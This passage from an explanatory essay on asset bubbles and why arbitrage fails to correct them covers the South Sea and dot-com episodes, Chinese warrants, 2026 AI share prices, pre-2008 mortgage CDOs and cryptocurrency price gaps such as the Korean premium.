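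Suppose that traders notice the overpricing at a steady rate over ten months, and that the bubble bursts when 40 per cent of them have sold. It would burst after four months if each trader sold on noticing, but after 16 months if each waited a year before selling. For the last six of those 16 months, every trader would know that the price was too high.

Waiting can be sensible. A trader gains by holding on for another month as long as

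chance of a crash that month × loss in a crash < gain from another month's rise.

If the price is rising by 3 per cent a month more than a safe asset pays and a crash would cost 20 per cent, an investor should stay until the monthly chance of a crash reaches 15 per cent. If she expects other investors to wait, that chance is low at first, so she waits too. As the price rises further above value, a crash would cost her more, so she tolerates a lower chance of one. Once the price is twice the value, a crash would cost half her investment, and she should leave when the monthly chance reaches 6 per cent.

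Unlike Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs, who run short of money, these traders have enough to end the bubble at any time if they sell together. But they have no common date on which to sell. A public event can provide one even if it reveals little about value, so prices can fall by more than the news justifies.

Asako and Ueda (2014), in *The Boy Who Cried Bubble*, used the model to study whether an official warning could be such an event. They found that a warning stops a bubble if investors believe the authorities would issue it only around the time the bubble begins. If investors think it might be premature, it cannot stop the bubble at once. An early warning can still shorten the bubble, but a late one can lengthen it.

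### Trading records from 1720 and 2000

The South Sea Company was a British firm that took over much of the government's debt in exchange for its own shares. Its share price rose from about £130 in January 1720 to nearly £1,000 that summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (2004), Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth used the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a small London bank, to see what an informed investor did. They report that the bank bought the shares during the boom, sold in time and made a large profit.

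Temin and Voth argue that the bank knew the price was too high. When customers offered South Sea shares as security for loans, it valued them far below the market price. It could have bet on a fall, and its partners were trading with their own money, so neither short-selling limits nor nervous clients can explain why it bought instead. Its decision to buy fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model well.

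The evidence suggests that the bank knew but does not prove it, since any careful lender would discount a very volatile share. Hoare's is also only one bank, and its records survive partly because the bank still exists. The South Sea Company's own bankers stopped paying their creditors in September 1720. A historian who had only those bankers' books might conclude that informed investors had been caught up in the boom.

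In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel used the quarterly reports in which large American investors must list their shareholdings. Hedge funds held a lot of technology stock during the dot-com boom, but they tended to cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. The reports omit short positions, so the funds might have had unreported bets against the sector, but their returns rose and fell with technology shares, which suggests that they did not. The study found that the funds mostly did well, although The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website, claims that most of them failed to get out in time.

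Julian Robertson, who ran one of the largest hedge funds, avoided technology shares. According to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, he foresaw their collapse but closed his fund just before it came. For a manager whose clients could withdraw their money, holding the shares as they rose was safer than avoiding them too early.

The hedge funds may have sold before the fall through foresight or luck, and the reports do not record what the managers believed. But Brunnermeier and Nagel found that the funds timed their sales well share by share, which is harder to explain by luck than one well-timed exit. The funds' buying is also direct evidence against Friedman's argument in this case, because they were successful speculators and did not push prices towards value during the boom.

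### Chinese warrants that were almost certain to expire worthless

A group of put warrants that traded in China between 2005 and 2008 was clearly overpriced, whereas critics can always argue that South Sea or internet shares might have been worth their price. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. The Chinese stock market rose so far in those years that these rights became useless.

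Suppose a warrant allows its owner to sell a share for 8 yuan and the share trades at 40. Chinese exchanges limited a share's fall to 10 per cent a day. With 15 trading days left, the share could fall at most to

40 × 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 8.2 yuan,

so the warrant was certain to expire worthless, whatever anyone believed about the company. No model of risk is needed to value it at zero.

Wei Xiong and Jialin Yu's *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (2011) documents more than a dozen warrants that traded at substantial prices although they were almost certain to expire worthless. The typical warrant changed hands about three times a day. Traders could not sell warrants short, but they could buy and resell them on the same day, which they could not do with ordinary shares.

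Both facts favour the resale explanation. Nobody who valued only the final payment would have bought the warrants, so buyers must have expected to resell them or misunderstood what they owned. The warrants also had a known value and a fixed end, like the assets that formed bubbles in laboratory experiments. They show that a bubble can form on a real exchange, with real money. But they were a small part of the Chinese market, popular with individual investors, and professionals had no way to bet against them, so the episode is little guide to whether a bubble could form in the shares of the largest American companies, which anyone can short.

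### A rational case for dot-com prices

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi asked *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) and answered "not necessarily". They start from the fact that uncertainty about a company's growth raises its value. Take a share with a $4 dividend next year and a fair return of 7 per cent. If investors know that dividends will grow at 3 per cent, it is worth $100. If growth is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, it is worth either 4/0.06 or 4/0.02, and the average is

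½ × $67 + ½ × $200 ≈ $133.

Average growth is the same, but the share is worth a third more, because fast growth adds more value than slow growth removes. If investors then learn that growth will be 1 per cent, the price halves. The price would have boomed and crashed without anyone making a mistake.

Internet companies were new, and nobody knew which would survive. Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify Nasdaq prices at their peak, and found the amount high but plausible. The same uncertainty would help explain why those shares were so volatile, which gives the estimate some independent support.

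However, they worked backwards from the prices, so they showed only that investors could have been reasonable. Their model also cannot explain Palm's share price, because no belief about hand-held computers justifies a negative value for the rest of 3Com. So at least some dot-com prices were wrong, but that does not establish how wrong the Nasdaq was as a whole.

### AI shares in 2025 and 2026

Investors faced the same problem with AI. According to AP's *Is there an AI bubble?*, Bank of England officials warned in October 2025 about the growing risk from technology share prices. Goldman Sachs reached a different conclusion in a report published in London the same day, CEIBS notes.

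Over the next year, AI shares repeatedly fell sharply and recovered quickly. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes sell-offs in software, memory-chip and other AI shares, including one in September after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Chip shares recovered from the September sell-off within about a week. A column of 1 December, *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), dates the peak of the boom to early October 2026, a year after the Bank's warning.

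The Nasdaq Composite fell 5 per cent on 5 November, its biggest one-day drop in 19 months. Martin writes in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that voters in several American states had just backed limits on data centres. By early December, an index of chip makers was 45 per cent below its peak, Nvidia was down nearly 40 per cent and Oracle 70 per cent. The S&P 500 had not closed 20 per cent below its high, the usual threshold for a bear market.

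The fall in chip shares is larger than the 40 per cent that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, but its cause is unclear. The votes could have been the kind of public event that Abreu and Brunnermeier describe, which lets nervous traders sell together. They were also real bad news, because delays to data centres reduce their suppliers' profits. Interest rates had risen as well, which lowers the value of shares even if investors' mood doesn't change. But rates fit the timing less well, since Martin observed that Treasury bond prices had begun to rise, so yields were falling.

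### Circular financing and Anthropic's listing

Much of the worry concerned companies that invest in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and any future sales to the developer. According to Martin, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, found that nearly 29 per cent of AI firms' investment deals were in other AI firms. More than half of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms.

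Because of these arrangements, sales are weaker evidence of demand than they look, and losses at one firm can spread to others. The arrangements do not prove that anyone overpaid, because a supplier may know better than most investors which customers will succeed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. According to its filing, as quoted in an adviser's article in Kiplinger, revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and the company made an operating loss of $1.3 billion after spending $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure.

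For investors to earn 10 per cent a year at that price, with no dividends, Anthropic would have to be worth roughly $2.4 trillion after five years. At 25 times earnings, that would require a yearly profit of about $97 billion. A company whose revenue has grown thirteenfold in a year might earn that much, or cheaper rivals might take its customers. This is the kind of uncertainty Pástor and Veronesi had in mind, and it makes the right price very hard to estimate. By 20 November the shares had lost much of their gain since the listing.

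Owen Lamont, the economist who had studied Palm with Richard Thaler, was more willing to judge. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that Lamont put the chance that American shares were already in an AI bubble at 70 per cent, though in January he had said they were not. He changed his mind mainly because companies had begun to sell more shares than they bought back. A company can act as an arbitrageur in its own shares by issuing more when they are overpriced, without having to borrow any from a reluctant lender.

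American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the year to 12 November, compared with net purchases of $69 billion a year earlier. But $2.2 trillion of that was SpaceX, which Lamont counted at its full market value when it listed in June. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion. Greenwood and colleagues, who found that issuance helps predict crashes, measured the percentage of companies that issued stock, so SpaceX would hardly affect their measure. Lamont also acknowledged that companies might be selling shares to raise money for data centres, whatever they thought of the price.

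### An index of bubble warnings

In *Crying Wolf*, economists at London Business School and Cambridge tried to measure bubble risk by using language models to score about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, published over 170 years, for signs of speculation. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, reported the result as a 97 per cent chance of an AI bubble, based on the reading for the end of September 2026. The index stood at 94 per cent before the dot-com crash, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*.

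On average, the articles in the study implied a 20 per cent chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses followed only about 5.7 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore looked for periods when warnings were unusually intense by the magazine's own standards. In the one and two years after such periods, the Nasdaq tended to earn less than the S&P 500, even after the researchers allowed for valuations, past returns and interest rates.

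That finding is relevant to Fama's demand because it concerns later returns. The 97 per cent figure is harder to interpret. It is the probability of being in a bubble, not of a crash by a particular date, and calculating it requires deciding which past booms were bubbles. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* suggests that the long slump after 2000 may account for much of the Nasdaq result. Language models were also trained on accounts of how the dot-com boom ended, which could affect how they score an article from 1999 unless the researchers prevented it. The index is a reason for caution, but 97 per cent probably implies more certainty than anyone could have.

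### The case against a bubble

The companies at the centre of the AI boom were much more profitable than most dot-com companies. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion. After the autumn fall, its shares traded at 9.8 times the profits analysts expected for the next year, down from 25 times in January, according to Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage*. The S&P 500 traded at 19.5 times the past year's earnings, about its 30-year average. Lamont himself called the market "not absurdly overvalued".

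Prices fell during the autumn while profit forecasts rose. Analysts raised their forecasts for Advanced Micro Devices, another chip designer, by 23 per cent after the end of September, and its shares fell by 31 per cent. Either investors had become too gloomy or they no longer believed the forecasts. They had some reason for doubt, because the forecasts assumed that large technology companies would spend even more on data centres in 2027. Mint quotes an investment manager who recalled that earnings also fell after 2000. If Nvidia's profits halved, the same share price would be almost 20 times earnings instead of 9.8 times.

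The economist Kenneth French, Fama's long-time co-author, thought before prices fell in the autumn that investors might have underestimated AI. He told CBS News (*The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*) that there was not enough information to judge whether prices were too high or too low. The fall has added little information, because prices would have dropped either if a bubble had begun to burst or if reasonable investors had learned that data centres would be slower and more expensive to build. Profits over the next few years should help to distinguish the two explanations, but even a collapse in profits would not show whether investors could have foreseen it in October 2026.

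## Loan and security records: how mortgage securities were mispriced before 2008

Economists already know how most of the mortgage securities sold before the 2008 financial crisis turned out, whereas it may take years to learn whether AI shares were worth their 2026 prices. These securities paid investors from the monthly payments on American home loans. Issuers supplied data on every loan, so economists can compare what investors and rating agencies expected with what borrowers paid. Some banks also wrote down how likely they thought a fall in house prices was and how much it would cost. These records matter because heavy losses alone would not prove that the original prices were wrong.

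### Pools and tranches

Securitization means pooling loans and selling claims on the payments. If all the claims share the payments equally, each is as risky as the average loan. To create safer claims, a bank divides the pool into tranches, which bear losses in a set order.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two loans. Each has a 10 per cent chance of default and pays $1 unless it defaults, in which case it pays nothing. A bank sells two tranches backed by the loans, each promising $1. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time, and the junior tranche fails 19 per cent of the time. But if the loans always default together, the senior tranche fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as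 a single loan.

The bank can then repeat the process by combining the junior tranches of two such pools and selling a new senior tranche that fails only if both junior tranches fail. If defaults are independent, this happens 3.6 per cent of the time (0.19 × 0.19). The bank has turned two claims that are riskier than the original loans into one that looks safer than those loans. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of debts and divided into tranches. The CDOs at the centre of the crisis were second-level securities like this one, typically built from 90 to 100 lower-ranked tranches of mortgage pools.

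Suppose the bank has misjudged the loans, and each really has a 20 per cent chance of default. The new senior tranche then fails 13 per cent of the time. The bank could also be right about the average but overlook what the loans have in common. Suppose house prices rise nine times out of ten, and each loan then has a 5 per cent chance of default. When they fall, the chance is 55 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the tranches now fail at different rates:

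| Security | 10% default chance, independent | 20% default chance, independent | 10% on average, depending on house prices | The same loans when house prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche | 1% | 4% | 3% | 30% |
| Junior tranche | 19% | 36% | 17% | 80% |
| Senior tranche made from two junior tranches | 3.6% | 13% | 7% | 64% |

The second-level tranche fails twice as often as the bank thought, and almost nine-tenths of its failures come when house prices fall.

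### What the ratings missed

Most buyers relied on rating agencies, which grade securities by how likely they are to default or how much investors should expect to lose. The safer grades differ little in risk. The rating agency Fitch puts the chance of default over ten years at 0.19 per cent for a corporate bond rated AAA, the top grade, and 3.74 per cent for one rated BBB, near the bottom of the range considered fairly safe.

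Coval and colleagues tested how ratings would change if the estimated chance of default was wrong. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with each bond having a 5 per cent chance of default over five years. In each pool, a middle tranche bore losses between 6 and 12 per cent of the pool's value, and a senior tranche bore anything beyond that. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The new pool's middle tranche qualified for an AAA rating, but it was far more sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of default than the original senior tranches were. If the bonds' true chance of default was 7.5 per cent, its rating dropped to the BBB range. At 10 per cent, it lost half its expected payments, while the original senior tranches lost only about 0.01 per cent of theirs.

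Investors had little long-term experience with subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit records. Lenders made about $97 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. In March 2007, an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch what would happen to Fitch's model if house prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long time. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely and that losses might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

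Even an accurate rating does not show whether a security is likely to fail in good times or bad. A security that fails at random and one that fails only in a severe recession can have the same rating, but investors should pay less for the second, because it loses money when their other assets are also doing badly. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) found that many structured securities paid investors far less for this risk than other investments with similar payoffs. The paper was first drafted in March 2007, before most of the losses, so its finding does not rely on hindsight. This makes it better evidence of mispricing than the later losses, although it depends on a model of how the securities would perform in a recession.

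Regulation added to the demand because banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. A slightly higher return on an AAA tranche was therefore very attractive to them.

### Why the correction came late

A trader who saw the problem early had few ways to profit from it. Nobody can borrow a house and sell it short. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, note that repeated attempts to create markets for hedging house prices had failed to attract enough traders. The trader could short housebuilders' shares, but those might rise even if house prices fell, and shorting them carried the usual costs and risks. The lower-ranked mortgage tranches were small and seldom traded, which made them hard to borrow.

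Credit default swaps solved this problem. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller covers any losses on a particular bond. This works like insurance, except that the buyer does not have to own the bond. Banks agreed on standard swaps for mortgage securities in 2005. In January 2006 they launched the ABX, a family of indices that each track the cost of insuring 20 subprime securities with the same rating. An ABX index falls when insurance becomes more expensive. By the time the ABX launched, American house prices had doubled since 2000 and were close to their peak.

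The bet still cost money to hold. According to Living Economics, a teaching website, the hedge fund manager John Paulson paid about $1 to insure every $100 of the riskiest mortgage tranches. If a fund with $100 million of capital paid that rate each year to insure $1 billion of bonds, it would lose a tenth of its initial capital every year until the bonds failed. Its losses couldn't exceed the premiums, which would make the trade safer than shorting GameStop, but its clients would see only losses in the meantime, with no date by which the bet had to pay off.

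Paulson found it hard to interest investors in betting against mortgage securities. One investor observed that Paulson specialised in mergers, and that the leading mortgage traders were far more optimistic than he was (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*). Paulson's simple argument, based on public data, was that house prices had risen so much faster than usual that they would have to fall by almost 40 per cent to return to their long-run trend. He made $15 billion when the securities collapsed.

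Bets against mortgages also helped banks make more CDOs, because a CDO could sell the insurance that pessimists wanted to buy. A CDO that insured a BBB tranche collected premiums and bore losses much as if it owned the tranche, so banks could create new CDOs without new home loans. If pessimists bought insurance on a $15 million tranche five times over, optimists could take on $75 million of risk in addition to the tranche itself. In Abacus, a 2007 deal that Goldman Sachs arranged, Paulson bet against the securities and two European banks took the other side. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Goldman of failing to disclose that Paulson had helped choose the securities.

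In *Collateral Damage* (2011), Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams traced the same BBB bonds and swaps into many different CDOs. They also found that banks often could not sell the lower tranches of CDOs to outside investors, so they put these tranches into other CDOs.

Short sellers of Palm added to the supply of its shares, which helped bring the price down. Pessimists who bought insurance against mortgage losses likewise added to the supply of mortgage risk. But CDOs turned much of that risk into AAA tranches for sale to investors who would not have bought BBB ones. For a while, the pessimists' bets therefore seem to have increased the amount of money at risk more than they lowered prices.

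Prices eventually fell. An ABX index of BBB securities that began trading in early 2007 dropped from 98.35 to about 5 by August 2008. Gorton (2008) argues in *The Subprime Panic* that ABX trading brought together information about subprime mortgages that had been scattered among many investors. Defaults were rising at the same time, so it is hard to say how much sooner prices would have fallen if the index had existed in 2003.

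### Whether insiders knew

In one popular account of the crisis, bankers knew that the loans were bad and sold them to investors who did not. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at what people in the business did with their own homes. Bank records alone are a poor test, because an employee who expects a crash may still sell mortgage securities to earn that year's bonus.

They took names from the attendance list of a large securitization conference in January 2006 and used public records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. For comparison, they traced 400 analysts who covered shares outside the housebuilding industry and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property.

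If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 among the share analysts and 8.2 among the lawyers. The gap between managers and share analysts was larger in Southern California than in New York, even though the boom was more extreme in California. The managers' homes also performed worse as investments from 2000 to 2010.

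The managers' pay had grown quickly, which could explain some of the purchases. Among those who bought homes, average income on mortgage applications rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But managers who expected the mortgage business to collapse would not have counted on their bonuses continuing. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought more cautiously for their incomes than the other groups did, though they warn that the income data are noisy.

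This is good evidence that most mid-level managers did not expect a national housing crash. It is weaker evidence about what they thought of the securities they sold, since few would have lived in homes with subprime mortgages. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers made other bets against housing. Some people clearly knew that standards were low. One rating agency analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But someone could think the loans were careless and still believe that rising house prices would cover the losses.

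### Shared optimism about house prices

Foote and colleagues argue that the belief that house prices would keep rising was the main cause of the crisis. When prices rise, a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house and repay the loan, and a lender who has to repossess it loses little. If everyone expects prices to keep rising, it makes sense to lend to people with poor credit or no proof of income.

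Their best evidence is a report from August 2005 by analysts at Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that failed in 2008. The analysts expected a pool of subprime loans to lose 11.1 per cent if house prices stopped rising, and 17.1 per cent if prices fell by 5 per cent a year, which they called a "meltdown". Investors later expected losses of about 22 per cent on similar loans, after a fall in house prices that was worse than the meltdown case. The analysts therefore understood quite well how falling house prices would affect losses.

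But they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5 per cent, and flat prices 15 per cent. In their other three scenarios, prices kept rising and losses were between 1 and 6 per cent. The expected loss across all five scenarios was at most about 7 per cent. One bad outcome doesn't prove that the 5 per cent probability was wrong, but Lehman's central forecast, growth of 5 per cent a year, was high by historical standards. Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1 per cent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

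Foote and colleagues add that deception alone should have made the market smaller. A buyer who suspects that the seller of a used car is hiding a fault will offer less or walk away. Mortgage investors had plenty of reason to be suspicious, but they bought more of these loans even though issuers openly labelled the ones for which nobody had checked the borrower's income, and newspapers discussed lenders' incentive to be careless with loans they meant to sell.

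This argument makes it unlikely that deception was the main cause, but it does not show that lenders were blameless. Cheng and colleagues cite many studies that found lenders screened subprime borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans, and point out that bad incentives and optimistic beliefs can reinforce each other. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that other people's mistakes do not excuse regulators, who let households with little information bet many times their wealth on house prices.

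Optimism about house prices also cannot explain why insurance was so cheap. Lehman's mortgage analysts gave their two bad scenarios a combined 20 per cent chance, and either would have wiped out the lowest-ranked subprime tranches. On those odds, $100 of insurance on such a tranche was worth about $20. Five years of premiums would have cost $5 at $1 a year, or $15 at $3 a year. This comparison is rough because premiums varied by tranche and date, but it suggests that the sellers of insurance were more optimistic than Lehman's analysts.

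A likely reason is that different people priced the two kinds of security. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans and could calculate what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. CDO analysts looked at how closely the prices of insurance on different BBB tranches had moved together in the past. Those prices came from years without a national fall in house prices, so the tranches seemed largely unrelated. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank was creating and investing in CDOs made from such tranches.

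Payment by issuers cannot fully explain why rating agencies gave high grades. Issuers paid for ratings on both mortgage securities and CDOs, but Foote and colleagues point out that the AAA ratings failed far more often on CDOs. The agencies rated the two with different methods, though being paid by issuers may have made them less eager to question a weak method.

### Losses on mortgage bonds and CDOs

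Most of the AAA tranches created directly from home loans lost little. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that AAA securities without backing from the government's mortgage agencies had lost an average of 2.3 per cent by 2013. A passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) puts the loss at 0.42 per cent for subprime AAA securities and 2.2 per cent for those backed by prime loans, which went to borrowers with good credit.

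Subprime AAA tranches did well because other investors bore the losses first. Suppose lower tranches make up $20 of a $100 pool, and lenders recover half of what they are owed when a borrower defaults. Then 40 per cent of borrowers can default before the AAA tranche loses anything. If the pool loses $22, the AAA investors lose $2 out of $80, or 2.5 per cent. AAA tranches of riskier pools often had more protection.

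The same loss would wipe out a CDO made from the lower tranches. Suppose a BBB tranche bears losses between 5 and 8 per cent of its pool. If every pool loses 22 per cent, all such tranches are worthless, and so is every tranche of a CDO that owns nothing else. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10 per cent of the AAA mortgage securities created in 2006, but on about 90 per cent of the AAA tranches of CDOs backed by mortgage securities. *Collateral Damage* estimates that the 727 CDOs of this kind issued between 1999 and 2007 would lose $420 billion, or 65 per cent of the $641 billion investors had put in.

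By comparison, NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* puts losses through 2013 on all the mortgage securities that Ospina and Uhlig studied at less than $350 billion, about 6.5 per cent of their value before the crisis. The two totals are not strictly comparable because they cover different assets and periods. But CDOs could lose more than the underlying bonds, because several CDOs could insure the same bond. Buyers of that insurance, such as Paulson, gained what the CDOs lost on it.

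The worst overpricing before the crisis was therefore in CDOs and the lower mortgage tranches. AAA mortgage securities were less safe than their rating implied, but investors who bought them at full price and held them usually got nearly all their money back. Government rescues and lower interest rates probably reduced their losses.

### Prices that fell too far

During the crisis, the prices of AAA mortgage securities seem to have been too low. Stanton and Wallace (2011) found in *The Bear's Lair* that prices on the AAA version of the ABX did not fit any reasonable assumption about defaults and were only weakly related to how well borrowers were repaying the loans in the index.

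A security's price can be too low for expected losses alone to explain. Suppose the AAA securities in the pool with $80 of AAA securities and $20 of lower tranches trade at 40 cents on the dollar. If that price reflected only expected losses, those losses would be $48 on the AAA securities and the full $20 on the lower tranches, or $68 in total. But if lenders recover half of every defaulted loan, the pool can lose at most $50, even if every borrower defaults.

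Part of the gap could be a reward for risk, since investors in a panic demand a high return for holding anything that might lose money. Gorton (2008) emphasizes in *The Panic of 2007* that nobody knew which firms would bear the subprime losses or how large the losses would be. Lenders therefore had reason to withdraw from firms that might hold bad CDOs, and those firms might then have to sell good securities too. A trader who thought AAA insurance was too expensive could sell it, but would have had to post more collateral whenever the index fell. This exposed her to the margin spirals that Brunnermeier and Pedersen described.

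Banks widely used ABX prices to value their own mortgage securities. Those that did reported far larger losses on AAA securities than the securities eventually suffered, which reduced the banks' capital when they most needed it.

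## Exchange and blockchain data: price gaps and collapses in cryptocurrency

Bitcoins are identical and trade on many exchanges at once, so their prices are easier to compare than those of mortgage pools, which all differ. If bitcoin costs more on one exchange than on another, the law of one price has failed. Researchers can detect this failure without knowing what a bitcoin is worth, which is useful because bitcoin pays its owner nothing and economists have no agreed way to value it.

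Bitcoin transfers also appear on a blockchain, a public ledger. But the ledger doesn't record all trading, because exchanges match customers' orders on private books. *Who are the arbitrageurs?* (2021) points out that arbitrageurs keep coins and cash on several exchanges so they can react quickly and rebalance later. Their transfers therefore need not coincide with the price gaps they trade on.

### The Korean premium

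Makarov and Schoar (2019), in *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets*, studied 34 exchanges in 19 countries between January 2017 and February 2018. From December 2017 to early February 2018, bitcoin cost an average of over 15 per cent more in South Korea than in the United States, and 40 per cent more for several days. Traders call this gap the kimchi premium. The gap with the United States was about 10 per cent for Japan and 3 per cent for Europe, while prices on exchanges within one country typically differed by less than 1 per cent. A gap usually closed within two days, and none lasted more than a month.

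Suppose a bitcoin costs $15,000 in the United States and the equivalent of $18,000 in Korea. A trader buys one in the United States, sends it to a Korean exchange and sells it for won. Makarov and Schoar put a large trader's costs at no more than 0.75 per cent, or about $110, so she makes almost $2,900.

The blockchain takes about an hour to record the trader's transfer, and the Korean price could fall in the meantime. *Building Trust Takes Time* (2018) finds that most price differences between exchanges are too small to compensate traders for this risk and their costs, but a 20 per cent gap is far larger. She could not remove the risk by selling short in Korea, because Korean exchanges did not allow it. She could instead keep some bitcoin in Korea and sell it at the same time as she bought more in the United States, but then she would have to trust the exchange with her coins. In 2014, customers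 of the Mt. Gox exchange learned that thieves had taken 650,000 bitcoins from it.

The trader's hardest step is getting her money out of Korea. Her proceeds are in won, and she needs dollars to repeat the trade. Korean residents who moved more than $50,000 abroad in a year had to document their reasons, and the authorities did not always approve the transfers. She would pass that threshold with her third bitcoin. Foreigners generally could not open accounts on Korean exchanges.

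To test whether these controls mattered, Makarov and Schoar compared the price of ether, another cryptocurrency, in bitcoin in Korea and elsewhere. Trading one coin for the other does not require moving any won. When bitcoin cost over 20 per cent more in Korea, the ether–bitcoin rate differed by only about 3 per cent. This fits the capital-controls explanation, but it does not rule out fear of Korean exchanges, which would affect both coins alike. However, Makarov and Schoar also found that Korean exchanges had heavy trading and small bid–ask spreads, which one would not expect if customers distrusted them.

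Makarov and Schoar suspect that large institutions could have got around capital controls but stayed out because the market was so lightly regulated. Price gaps within countries also widened when those between countries were largest, which suggests that the traders who did take part had little capital.

The premium nearly disappeared in late 2019 and returned in the rally of early 2021, according to CoinDesk. It reached about 10 per cent in early 2025, according to The Weal's *Why Bitcoin’s Kimchi Premium Is Fading as South Korea Cracks* (2026). By June 2026 it had become a discount, with a bitcoin costing about 2.5 million won (roughly $1,600) less in Korea than abroad. Edaily's *한국서 비트코인 250만원 더 싸다…코스피에 밀린 코인 '역김치 프리미엄’* (2026) attributed the discount to a booming Korean stock market and uncertainty about regulation. The discount, the longest on record, ended in late August, a month in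 which bitcoin rose 25 per cent.

A trader who exploits a Korean discount sends bitcoin out of the country and brings money in, so limits on sending money abroad do not explain the discount. But CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin's Korea Premium Flips Positive After Its Longest Losing Streak* notes that Korean companies cannot open exchange accounts to buy bitcoin. That left the trade mostly to individuals, who may not have found a gap of this size worth the effort.

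### Futures and forced liquidation

Bitcoin futures have traded well above bitcoin's current price, even though capital controls do not separate the two markets. In *Crypto Carry*, Schmeling, Schrimpf and Todorov (2023) found that the gap averaged about 10 per cent a year between 2019 and early 2022, and at times exceeded 40 per cent. Interest rates explained only about 2 per cent of its variation. The gap widened after bitcoin's price rose and when more people joined bitcoin forums on Reddit. Small investors seem to have paid extra for futures because these let them make large bets with little money. Some crypto exchanges required margin of less than 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at the regulated Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

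An arbitrageur can buy a bitcoin for $50,000 and sell a three-month future at $51,250. If she holds both until the contract expires, she makes $1,250, or 10 per cent a year on the price of the coin. But the exchange in Chicago also requires about $25,600 of margin, which cuts her return to 6.6 per cent a year. If bitcoin jumps to $60,000 and the future to $62,000, she owes the exchange $10,750 in cash at once. Her coin has gained $10,000, but the exchange does not accept it as collateral. If she can't pay, the exchange liquidates her position, closing the contract at a loss to her.

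She can protect herself by keeping cash in reserve, but covering a 50 per cent rise in the futures price would take about another $25,600 and reduce her return to under 5 per cent a year, before any interest on the cash. A 10 per cent gap is therefore much less attractive to a careful trader than it looks. Crypto exchanges also accept bitcoin as collateral, but then she has to leave it with them.

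Liquidations are common when the gap is wide. Schmeling and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in the gap predicted that liquidations of short positions would rise over the next month by the equivalent of 44 per cent of all outstanding contracts. Some of those short sellers were probably betting on a fall in bitcoin rather than on the gap, so the figure overstates arbitrageurs' losses.

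### Grayscale and companies that hold bitcoin

The Grayscale Bitcoin Trust let Americans own bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. Wealthy investors could give the trust bitcoin in return for new shares, but had to wait six months or more before selling them to the public. Nobody could turn shares back into bitcoin. In December 2020 the shares traded at about 40 per cent more than the value of the bitcoin behind them, and hedge funds borrowed bitcoin to exchange for new shares. The premium vanished in February 2021, as the supply of shares grew and cheaper funds opened in Canada, so hedge funds still waiting to sell their shares faced losses.

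By December 2022, shares in Grayscale's bitcoin trust traded at a discount of almost 50 per cent to the value of the bitcoin they represented. As with closed-end funds, there was no set date for the gap to close, and fees justified part of it. But Grayscale's fee of 2 per cent a year would take 34 years to use up half the bitcoin.

The discount shrank during 2023 as investors increasingly expected regulators to let the trust become an exchange-traded fund, and it was close to zero when the trust converted in January 2024. Trading firms could then redeem shares whenever they traded below the value of the underlying bitcoin, and the gap has since usually been below 1 per cent. The bitcoin in the trust had not changed, so this is good evidence that the lack of a redemption right had sustained the discount.

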